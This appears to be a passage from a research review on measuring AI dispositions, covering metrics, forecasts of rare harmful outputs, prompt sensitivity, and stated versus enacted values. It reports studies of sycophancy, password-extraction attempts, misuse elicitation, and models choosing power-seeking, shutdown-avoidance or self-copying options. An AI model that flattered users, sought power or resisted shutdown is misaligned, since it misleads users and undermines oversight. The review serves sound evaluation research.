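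The metric used to test a disposition can distort its curve. If a sabotage attempt counts only when an agent completes five separate steps, a smooth rise in the chance of completing each step will look like a late, sudden appearance of sabotage. A metric that counts a run as bad after a single bad step distorts the curve the other way. Over 20 independent steps, chances of 1%, 3% and 10% per step become 18%, 46% and 88% per run.

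Two papers give good replies, however. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a multiple-choice metric must reflect whether the model can tell right options from wrong ones, and that some smooth metrics don't. The Brier score, for example, adds up the squared errors of the probabilities. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on one letter averages 1.5, and a model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the second model's score is twice as good, even though neither model has learned anything about the questions. The paper still finds a tipping point in performance under continuous metrics once training loss falls low enough. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also notes remaining discontinuities in modular arithmetic and some translation tasks.

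*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models of the same size, trained from different random starting points, can split into a group that has learned the task and a group that hasn't, even when error is scored continuously. The chance of landing in the successful group rises with size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied this with ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It links the abrupt gains during training to the moment a model learns the attention patterns a task needs, which determine the earlier words it draws on.

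A jump under an all-or-nothing metric is weak evidence of a jump in the model, but a smooth average doesn't rule one out. If a disposition appeared at random across training runs, the average over many runs might rise gently, while a developer with one model per size might see the disposition appear at almost any size.

### What token probabilities gain and what they miss

An analyst with access to a model's probabilities can often skip sampling. If the answer is a single letter, one pass through the model gives its exact probability, whether that is 50% or one in a million. This removes sampling error and the measured rates of zero that occur when an answer never appears in the sample.

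Each step in calculating a multiple-choice score can make it harder to predict from training compute. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tracked this across five model families and twelve benchmarks. On a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the available options, that share fell to 40%. Scoring answers as right or wrong lowered the correlations again, and using the Brier score, which is continuous, did not restore them.

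A multiple-choice score is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. If the correct one of four options has a probability of 40%, the model answers correctly when the other three have 20% each, but incorrectly when one of them has 60%. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting all four probabilities, and shifts among the wrong options don't cancel out over many questions.

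The quantity that scales most predictably may reflect a capability rather than the disposition of interest. Suppose that, as a model grows, the log-probability of a harmful option rises from -8 to -2 and that of the harmless option from -8.5 to -1.5. Both trends are large and may be quite regular, but they mostly reflect the model learning to answer with a letter. The disposition is measured by the difference between the two log-probabilities (harmful minus harmless), which falls from 0.5 to -0.5, a much smaller change.

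Token probabilities also miss behavior that has no fixed wording or comes later in the response. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) scored most of their misuse tests by the probability of one prewritten harmful sentence, and they note that this misses responses that give the same information in other words. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) told a model to keep a password secret and sampled 8,064 full responses to attempts to extract it. The model leaked the password in 388 responses, and 170 of those leaks came after the first token, where a first-token score would have missed them. In another experiment, they trained models until the probability of starting with an offensive word had fallen by at least 47 orders of magnitude on the worst prompts. That was an excellent score, but the models' replies had collapsed,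 mostly into strings of asterisks.

Importance sampling is a middle option. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make it misbehave more often, sampled full responses from the altered model, and corrected for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful response, each occurrence of that response counts as one thousandth of a harmful response. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for sycophancy, though the test covered only 20 leading questions and two models. It needs access to the model's parameters, and a language model still has to judge each response.

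Their results also show that testing one answer per request can miss many requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 random samples per request, they answered 74.0% and 63.9% of the requests harmfully at least once.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

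A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts and then receive a billion after deployment. Jones and colleagues proposed a scaling law for extreme cases to address this situation. The law is based on the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a response sampled for a given prompt shows the behavior. A prompt that has never produced a harmful answer can still have an elicitation probability of one in a million, and a probability as high as one in a thousand is cause for concern.

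"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to it shows the bad behavior. It forecasts the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, the share of prompts whose probability exceeds a threshold, and the chance of at least one bad response if each prompt is run once. That last chance can be high even when every prompt's own probability is low. With 100,000 prompts that each have a one in 100,000 chance of a bad response, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

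The forecast, which they call the Gumbel-tail method, works as follows.

1. Convert each tested prompt's elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = -ln(-ln p). The score has no upper or lower limit. It is -2.63 for one in a million, -1.53 for 1% and 0.37 for 50%.

2. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Assume that for high scores ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative. This comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under broad conditions, the maximum of many random values tends toward one of three families of distributions. For one of them, the Gumbel family, the share above x is 1 - e^(-ε), where ε = e^(-(x-μ)/β) and μ and β set the location and spread. When x is large, ε is tiny and the share is almost equal to ε, so its logarithm is a straight line in x.

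3. Fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test.

4. Find the score Q that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S(Q) = 1/n gives -ln n = aQ + b, so Q = -(ln n + b)/a.

5. Convert back to a probability, p = e^(-e^(-Q)). Substituting Q gives -ln p = e^(b/a)·n^(1/a), a power law in the number of prompts.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability p above one in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has a p above one in ten thousand. Between these two thresholds, -ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The forecast multiplies -ln p by two thirds again for each further tenfold drop in the share of prompts.

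| One prompt in | -ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The second step is the weak point. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel family partly by analogy with the scaling laws for loss, but a given model's scores may not belong to that family, and ten scores may not be far enough into the tail.

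They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. They used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast results for as many as 90,000. The baseline, a log-normal method, fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest.

| Forecast of the highest elicitation probability | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
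|---|---|---|
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The second row matters for safety because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives a higher figure of 86% within a factor of ten, but for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000.

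A second set of tests is closer to dispositions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). The average error in forecasting the highest probability of choosing the misaligned option was 0.05, against 0.12 for the log-normal method. When no test prompt had produced a probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18. When the researchers combined each system prompt's answers to ten questions into one score, which is closer to a disposition than a single answer is, the two methods did about equally well.

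### Tests of the method in 2026

Schwarzer and Niekum ran the most direct test. They used 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true maximum was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast.

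Those factors are not much worse than the average error that Jones and colleagues found. The new finding is that they all go in the dangerous direction. The test was also hard because each fit used only 44 prompts, so the ten highest scores were almost a quarter of the data, too large a share to be much of a tail.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to several sources. When the fit uses ten points, chance variation in the highest test scores tends to push the forecast up. Curvature in the tail can push it either way. If deployment includes a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that the test missed, the forecast will be too low, however well the line fits. Whether the forecast is too high or too low on average can also depend on the amount of data. For a similar score on a larger set of WildChat prompts, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and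 clearly too high with 25,000.

Angell and colleagues report more encouraging results. They estimated elicitation probabilities for 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests and used a 30% sample to predict the worst case among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the unseen set was little more than twice the size of the sample, and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both. The results support using better probability estimates, which *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also proposes as an input to the forecast, but they provide little evidence about extrapolating a thousandfold.

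All of these forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Users who adapt their attacks to a new model break that assumption. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explicitly define an artificial distribution of prompts and measure how often rare behavior, such as extremely long responses, occurs under it. They estimate this probability in stages. If a tenth of prompts pass a first level of severity, a tenth of those pass a second, and a fifth of those reach the target, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. Their estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, so they advise reading them as controlled comparisons between models, not as predictions about real use.

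### From the number of prompts to the size of the model

The law that Jones and colleagues fitted is a function of the number of prompts sent to one model and doesn't include model size. Schwarzer and Niekum compared only the forecast's error across model sizes, and it showed no trend. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the forecast was off by a factor of 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next smallest and 246 for the largest.

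An analyst could plot a curve over model size by choosing a fixed level of rarity, such as the elicitation probability that one prompt in 1,000 exceeds, and plotting that probability's score ψ for each model, with prompts drawn from the same distribution. A fixed level doesn't depend on how many prompts the analyst tests, unlike the highest observed value.

It would also be better to measure the one-in-1,000 level than to forecast it, since 100 of 100,000 scored prompts lie beyond it. Forecasts with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude would be nearly useless as data points. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the slope across five evenly spaced model sizes would have a standard error of about 0.7 orders of magnitude per step. The worst-case probability would then have to change by a factor of more than 20 at each step for the trend to be distinguishable from noise.

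## How much do prompt wording and format change the estimate?

Once an analyst has fixed the situations and the scale, someone still has to write the prompts, and two people would write them differently. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) names five parts of a questionnaire prompt that can vary: the instruction, the wording of the items, the language, the labels of the choices and their order. Punctuation and spacing vary too, and so does the chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the model's. None of these should affect a measure of honesty or sycophancy. (Incentives and stakes are another matter, because changing them changes the situation.)

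Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known demonstration that prompt format affects scores, in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. On 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they kept the instructions and examples the same and changed only details such as capital letters, the colon after "Answer" and the spacing between fields. On one task, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by 76 percentage points between two formats. Across tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points. If scores are roughly normal across formats, the range of ten is about 3.1 standard deviations, so the typical standard deviation was around 2.4 points.

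A format that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points in one format, the losing model won by at least two points in a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both differences were statistically significant with 1,000 questions. Testing only one format would not have shown that the comparison between sizes depended on it.

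### An error that more samples cannot remove

Suppose an analyst draws k prompts at random from all the reasonable ways to ask the same thing, and takes n samples with each. If p is the average rate of the behavior and s is the standard deviation of the rate between prompts, the variance of the estimate is about

Var = s^2/k + p(1-p)/(kn)

The second term is ordinary sampling error. The first depends only on the number of prompts, so with a single prompt the standard error cannot fall below s. The table shows standard errors for a rate of 30% and a total of 1,000 samples, first for the typical spread from the formatting study and then for a much larger spread.

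| Prompts × samples each | s = 2.4 points | s = 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 | 2.8 | 10.1 |
| 5 × 200 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| 20 × 50 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 100 × 10 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

When the standard deviation across prompts, s, is 10 points, spreading the same total number of samples over twenty prompts instead of one cuts the standard error from 10.1 points to 2.7. Sampling one prompt more often cannot achieve the same reduction. When s is 2.4 points, twenty prompts remove nearly all of the error that adding prompts can remove.

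### Shifted curves and bent curves

Using one fixed prompt for every model can give the right slope even when the prompt's format biases the estimates. If five models, each ten times larger than the last, all lie at a true rate of 30%, and the format adds 10 points for every model, the measured curve is still flat, but at 40% instead of 30%.

Now suppose the format confuses small models more than large ones, so that it adds 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 points. The measured rates are then 46%, 38%, 34%, 32% and 31%. These lie exactly on a power law with a floor of 30% and an exponent of 0.30, the same form as the law for loss. The analyst would get a perfect fit and could forecast the next model's score correctly if the format stayed the same. But the curve would describe only how the format's effect shrinks, because the disposition is the same in every model.

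Whether an effect is constant across model sizes also depends on whether the plot shows rates or log-odds, because the same change in a rate changes the log-odds more when the behavior is rare. If the true rate changes with model size, a format that changes the measured rate by the same amount at every size will change the shape of the log-odds curve.

### Sycophancy and questionnaire scores

Most studies of prompt sensitivity measure accuracy, but Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, measured how sycophancy varies across prompts in nine open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They wrote each item in eight versions, one of them neutral. In six, the user adds a line saying, for example, that they are certain, have doubts, need reassurance, are upset, or know people who agree or disagree. In the last, the user asks the model for its independent judgment.

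Each response is labeled 1 if it is sycophantic and 0 if it is not. An item's sensitivity score is the average absolute difference between labels over all 28 pairs of versions. If m of the eight responses are sycophantic, the score is m(8-m)/28. The score is 0 when all eight responses match, 0.25 when one differs, and 0.57 when they split evenly.

The results depended on the kind of item. In open-ended requests for advice, most models sided with the user in nearly every version of the prompt, so sycophancy was high and sensitivity was low. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was sycophantic in 66.9% of neutral prompts and had a sensitivity score of 0.124. Models often varied more when they had to accept or reject, in one word, a statement containing an unsupported assumption, such as a guess about a partner's motives. On these statements, Llama-3.2-3B was sycophantic in 50.3% of neutral prompts and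 had a sensitivity score of 0.234. Results for posts whose writers an online community had judged to be in the wrong fell in between.

However, all seven added lines change more than the wording (a user who begs for reassurance, for example, puts social pressure on the model), so most of this score measures dependence on the situation. A smaller check in the same paper comes closer to isolating wording. Huang and colleagues wrote two paraphrases of each of three added lines and compared the paraphrases' average effect with that of the original line.

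| Items | Added line | Change in sycophancy, original wording | Change, average of paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | Needs reassurance | +22.4 points | +19.8 points |
| Statements | Is upset | -0.8 | +1.4 |
| Statements | Asks for independent judgment | -19.6 | -18.2 |
| Posts | Needs reassurance | +15.3 | +14.2 |
| Posts | Is upset | +5.2 | +6.1 |
| Posts | Asks for independent judgment | -4.2 | -2.9 |

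Adding a line to the prompt changed sycophancy by as much as 22.4 points, while rewording the line changed its effect by 0.9 to 2.6 points. This suggests that the estimate depends little on exact wording, although averaging two paraphrases can hide a difference between them.

The sensitivity score can't replace s in the variance formula. If a new wording makes a model sycophantic on ten items and stops it being sycophantic on ten others, the rate stays the same but the score rises. Random sampling can also raise the score. A model that agreed with each statement at random 30% of the time, whatever the prompt version, would average 0.42.

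Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires in English and Chinese, five times per language, then repeated everything with a slightly reworded prompt. Scores from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini changed relatively little, while some other models' scores shifted more, in some cases mainly in one language. The moral foundations questionnaire was the most sensitive to the prompt. The questionnaires on social dominance and sadistic impulses were comparatively stable, perhaps because most models score near the bottom of both, which limits how much their scores can vary.

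The size of the prompt effect is uncertain for two reasons. The researchers used the first prompt in April 2026 and the second in June, so changes to the hosted models may explain part of the difference. Their measure also averages absolute differences, so chance variation between runs makes it positive even if the prompt has no effect. Comparing two runs of the *same* prompt in the same way would show how much of the measured sensitivity is noise.

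Language is a borderline case, since a translation can change an item's meaning slightly. On average, models scored higher in Chinese than in English on purity, loyalty and authority but lower on fairness and agreeableness, and the pattern varied between models, so no single correction for language would work. Models also left 17.2% of items unanswered in English and 9.5% in Chinese, even after up to five attempts at each. For Kimi-K2 the figures were 34.1% and 6.5%. Because the scores average only the answered items, the English and Chinese scores are partly based on different questions. Much of each model's profile still carried over between languages. A classifier trained on English responses identified which model had produced a set of Chinese responses with up to 78% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

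### Does sensitivity fall with model size?

The evidence is mixed on whether accuracy is less sensitive to format in larger models. If larger models were always less sensitive, format effects would bend scaling curves in a predictable direction. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, under the worst alteration of each kind. Padding means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.

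| Model | Typos and spacing within the text | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |

In both open model families, the damage from typos decreases slowly as model size increases. Padding hurts the mid-sized Qwen model most, and paraphrasing has little effect except on GPT-5.

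Other comparisons also disagree on whether larger models are less sensitive to prompt wording and format. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images. Variation across formats fell from 7.1 points in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 2.6 in the 32-billion-parameter version, but rose from 3.9 points in a smaller Gemma-3 model to 5.9 in the 27-billion-parameter one. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier result for Llama-2-chat, in which the standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 at 7 billion parameters to 0.156 at 70 billion.

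The clearest downward trend in prompt sensitivity with model size comes from *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 50 open models. The researchers split the log-odds of the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words, and measured how much those contributions changed when the template did. Sensitivity fell with size within each model series, and the trend held for paraphrased open-ended tasks. But in their case studies, 60% to 80% of the important contributions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. A behavior rate depends only on the answers, so its spread may not fall by the same amount as this index.

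Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) report the largest set of measurements for dispositions in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They gave personality questionnaires to open models with 1 billion to several hundred billion parameters, in 250 random question orders. Answers to the same question varied less in larger models. But above 400 billion parameters, the standard deviation still exceeded 0.3 on a five-point scale, even though the models were set to always choose the most likely token.

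Two things may exaggerate that improvement. Larger models gave more extreme answers, and an average near the end of a scale leaves less room for variation. The models also saw their earlier answers while responding, which made models under 50 billion parameters much less consistent and larger ones more consistent. The trend would presumably be flatter if each question were asked in a fresh conversation. Paraphrasing the questions added further variation only in models with 50 billion parameters or more, and there were only four of those.

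Smaller studies give mixed evidence on whether larger models are less sensitive to prompt wording and format. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) found no clear relation between size and consistency under reordering in 15 models, although larger models were generally more consistent across its four tests. In the sycophancy study, the 70-billion-parameter model had the lowest average sensitivity score, but scores varied widely among models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. An analyst therefore can't assume in advance that sensitivity rises or falls with size and correct for it.

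### Is it the model or the scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from crude scoring, such as comparing the probabilities of the answer options instead of reading the model's reply. One of the paper's twelve templates told the model to begin its reply with "I have chosen option", which makes the model unlikely to start with the option itself. The score can then be badly wrong even if the model's written reply would have given the correct answer.

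They rescored the answers by having another language model compare each full response with the correct answer. On a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. It also fell for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 14.1 to 1.8, so the drop is not limited to recent models. This casts doubt on the size of the early formatting effects, since Sclar and colleagues also mainly ranked options by probability.

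Human graders confirmed the new scores. They also found that only 73% of questions got the same verdict under all twelve templates. The verdicts on the rest changed with the template, but changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly canceled out in the average.

Part of this argument also applies to dispositions. If an analyst reads the probability of a sycophantic option directly, a template that makes the model start with another word will distort the measurement in the same way. Scoring full responses would fix that, but there are three reasons to expect a smaller improvement.

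First, a questionnaire answer is often just a number. When a model replies "4" in one question order and "3" in another, parsing the text better can't make the answers equal. Tosato and colleagues discarded any run with an answer they could not parse, and a good deal of variation remained.

Second, accuracy is steadier because a model that knows the answer will tend to give it under any template, and many dispositions have no equivalent of knowing the answer. On a question of taste or judgment, the model may be close to evenly split. A format that adds 0.4 to the log-odds raises a rate of 50% by about 10 points and a rate of 95% by less than 2. In the human check by Hua and colleagues, agreement across templates was 86% on the fairly easy science questions and 52% on a set of graduate-level ones, which fits this explanation.

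Third, grading is harder without a correct answer to compare against. In the sycophancy study, the automatic judge of open-ended advice agreed with human labels in 86.4% of the cases that people could classify. If its errors were equally common in both directions, they would shrink every measured difference between prompts, and any slope with model size, by about 27%. The model would then look more stable across prompts than it was.

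In the sycophancy results, open-ended answers were less sensitive to the prompt than one-word answers, as expected. Answer format may not explain the difference, because the two sets of items also differed in content and most models were highly sycophantic on the open-ended ones. A direct test would collect full responses and one-word choices for the same items, using the same templates, and compare how much each varies across them.

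### Sampling prompts and reporting the spread

The simplest remedy is to use many prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* describes an evaluation of paraphrased instructions that covered 20 models, 39 tasks and 6.5 million instances. Most analysts can manage with far fewer instances by listing the acceptable instructions, labels, layouts and option orders, drawing twenty or more random combinations, and using the same combinations for every model. If there are two options, each order should appear in half the prompts to cancel any constant preference for whichever option comes first.

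The sample of prompt wordings should cover the ways people actually write. Language models often produce the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues warn that this may standardize the language and make questions easier. In the personality study, a Qwen3 model wrote the paraphrases and was also one of the models tested. Qin and colleagues found that adding a worked example to the prompt, another way to reduce sensitivity, helps with accuracy. It is a poor choice for measuring dispositions, because an example of an honest or flattering answer teaches the model the behavior that the test should measure.

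The next step is to treat prompts as random effects, meaning as a sample from all the prompts the analyst could have used. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes a similar view among researchers who treat a model as a population of responses drawn out by diverse prompts. For a scaling law, a simple version is

log-odds = a + b·x + u_j + v_j·x

Here x is the logarithm of model size and b is the average slope. For prompt j, u_j is a constant shift and v_j is a change in slope. The fit estimates how much u and v vary across prompts. Using the same prompts at every size removes u from the error in the slope, but not v. If v has a standard deviation of 0.2 per tenfold increase in size, the slope from one prompt has a standard error of at least 0.2, however many samples the analyst takes. Twenty prompts reduce that to about 0.045. A format can also suit one model for reasons unrelated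 to size, so a fuller version adds a term for each pair of prompt and model.

Estimating these terms requires running at least some prompts more than once. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance in a model's results to changes of prompt, but they ran each prompt once, so that share also includes any randomness in the model's answers.

Finally, studies should report the spread between prompts alongside the mean at every model size. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range, from the worst format to the best. The standard deviation is easier to compare between studies, because the expected range grows with the number of prompts, from about 3.1 standard deviations with ten to 5.0 with a hundred. Either way, the analyst has to allow for sampling error. With 50 samples per prompt and a rate of 30%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points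 between equivalent prompts. If a laboratory took fewer samples per prompt from its largest models to save money, and didn't subtract this noise, it would conclude that prompt sensitivity rises with size.

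## Do the values a model states predict what it does?

Asking a question in twenty wordings can give a steady estimate of how a model answers it, but can't show whether the model acts on the answer. A model's stated values are the priorities it reports when someone asks about them in general, for example whether honesty should come before loyalty. Its enacted values are the priorities shown by its choices in concrete situations. Many papers call these revealed preferences, a term from economics. (Statements that contradict a model's factual beliefs are a separate problem, which belongs to the measurement of honesty.)

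The difference between stated and enacted values matters for scaling laws partly because a questionnaire is quick and works on any model that can follow instructions, while a realistic task may need files, tools and a long run for every data point. If stated values predicted enacted ones, an analyst could fit the curve to questionnaire scores and skip the tasks.

Researchers measure stated values by asking a model to rate sentences such as "I am quick to express an opinion", or to say which of two values should take priority. They measure enacted values by putting the model in a situation where different values favor different choices, such as a one-paragraph dilemma with two options, a request for advice, or a long task with working tools. A model that picks an option in a dilemma is still only saying what it would do, so many measurements of enacted values are closer to measurements of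 stated values than the name suggests.

### Questionnaires against tasks

A simple way to put a number on the gap is to compare two probabilities. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked commercial models 23 general questions, each in ten paraphrases, and took the share of answers that favored a principle as its stated probability. They then posed concrete scenarios, changing one factor at a time, and took the share of choices that followed the same principle. The deviation is

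D = |P(principle in the scenarios) - P(principle in general)|

One general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In the matching scenarios, a driverless car can avoid five pedestrians by hitting one or two other people. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some of that is noise, because a model that chose at random, ten times on the general question and ten times in the scenario, would average 0.18. Some of the pairs are also badly matched. One general question is whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, but its scenario makes the model choose "she" or "he" for a nurse, without the neutral option that would be the most natural way to act on the stated principle.

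In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models two questionnaires, one on the five main personality traits and one on self-regulation, and compared the answers with behavior on tasks that look less like questions about values. The tasks included a card game that measures risk-taking, a word-association test for social bias, and moral dilemmas in which a user disagrees with the model's first answer. Two more scores measured honesty by how well calibrated the model's confidence was. Each model went through every condition 27 times, with three runs for each combination of three system prompts and three temperature settings (which control randomness).

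About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Chance would produce 5% at the usual threshold, so the questionnaires may carry some information about behavior. But only 52% of the significant associations had the direction that studies of people would predict, where chance would give 50%. Human psychology was therefore barely better than chance at predicting whether a higher score meant more of the behavior or less.

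Larger models may match the human direction more often. The smaller Llama and Qwen models matched it in 43% to 50% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 64%, GPT-4o in 68% and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 in 82%. Only the 82% figure was clearly above chance. Each percentage is based on at most 30 pairs of traits and tasks, so its standard error is about 9 points even if the pairs are independent.

These percentages also come from differences between runs of the *same* model, whereas the human findings concern differences between people. A person who filled in one questionnaire 27 times would produce little variation to explain. A model's self-reports could fail this test and still correctly show that it takes more risks than another model.

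The persona experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by changing the self-reports a lot. Han and colleagues told the models to be agreeable, then tested how well each score predicted whether a model had been given that instruction. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds of the instruction being present by about 52, while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03. Results varied somewhat between three ways of writing the persona, at least one of which had a significant but small effect on sycophancy. A persona with strong self-control also changed the questionnaire scores but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

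However, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, found that personas can change behavior. They wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 open models rate each character's agreeableness on a 40-item questionnaire. The models then played the characters while users stated opinions and asked for agreement. In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more often, with a correlation of 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation had no clear relation to model size, and it was negative (-0.48) in the largest model, GPT-OSS 20B.

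Two details limit what we can conclude from this about a model's own values. The model rated how well each statement described the *character*, so the questionnaire mainly tested whether it had understood the persona. Most personas, including many agreeable ones, also made models less sycophantic than they were with no persona. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with users 36% of the time as an ordinary assistant and 5% on average in character. Despite the high correlation, the more agreeable half of its personas differed from the less agreeable half by only about eight points.

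### Turning questionnaire items into situations

A fairer comparison would use statements and situations about the same behavior. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues at Google Research built one in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026). They started with 260 statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They removed those that make no sense for a chatbot, such as one about sweating when anxious, and rewrote the remaining 155 as recommendations. For example, a person's report of trying to see an opponent's point of view became advice to do so.

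A language model turned each recommendation into 16 situational judgment tests, which are short scenarios with two possible actions, one that follows the recommendation and one that goes against it. Three people checked every scenario, and 2,262 passed. The researchers told 25 models to commit to one action, collected 20 free-text replies per scenario, and had another model match each reply to an action.

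In one scenario, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user has not checked their savings or work schedule. All ten human annotators preferred to wait, while Grok 4 recommended booking. However, the researchers compared self-reports with behavior only in scenarios where fewer than 70% of the annotators agreed, so that common sense did not settle the answer. Every model rated itself below 4 on a seven-point scale of impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

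That contrast is weaker evidence against self-ratings than it seems, because the middle of a seven-point scale need not correspond to 50% of scenarios. Scenario writers can lower the rate of impulsive choices by giving haste worse consequences. Self-ratings also often failed to predict which models were more impulsive than others, which is a more serious problem because comparing rankings doesn't require the two scales to share a midpoint. Small errors can still change the ranking, though, if the models all rate themselves about the same.

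People show a milder version of the same gap. *Automatic Item Generation for Personality Situational Judgment Tests with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that human scores on situational judgment tests often correlate only weakly to moderately with personality questionnaires. One explanation is that the judgment tests measure knowledge of when a trait is useful rather than the trait itself.

That explanation is worrying for a scaling curve, because this kind of knowledge probably grows with the model. In the Google data, models below 25 billion parameters often matched human preferences only slightly more often than chance, even in scenarios where at least eight of ten annotators agreed. Larger models did much better, so a curve fitted to these recommendations may partly reflect capability.

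### A neutral answer can create a trend

The choice of answer options can matter as much as the choice between questions and situations. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models with LitmusValues, a framework from Chiu and colleagues (2025). Its 16 values, which include truthfulness, privacy, justice and creativity, come from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their models.

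Mahajan and colleagues measured stated values by asking the model to choose between every pair of values, in both orders and in five wordings, and ranking the values by how often each won. To measure enacted values, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which the model plays an AI system in a concrete role, such as monitoring a clinical trial. A language model had labeled the values behind each dilemma's two actions. Choosing an action counts as a win for the values behind it and a loss for those behind the alternative. The wins and losses are used to calculate each value's Elo rating, a system for ranking chess players in which beating a stronger opponent earns more points.

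This gives each model two rankings of the same 16 values. Spearman's rank correlation compares them:

ρ = 1 - (sum of d²)/680

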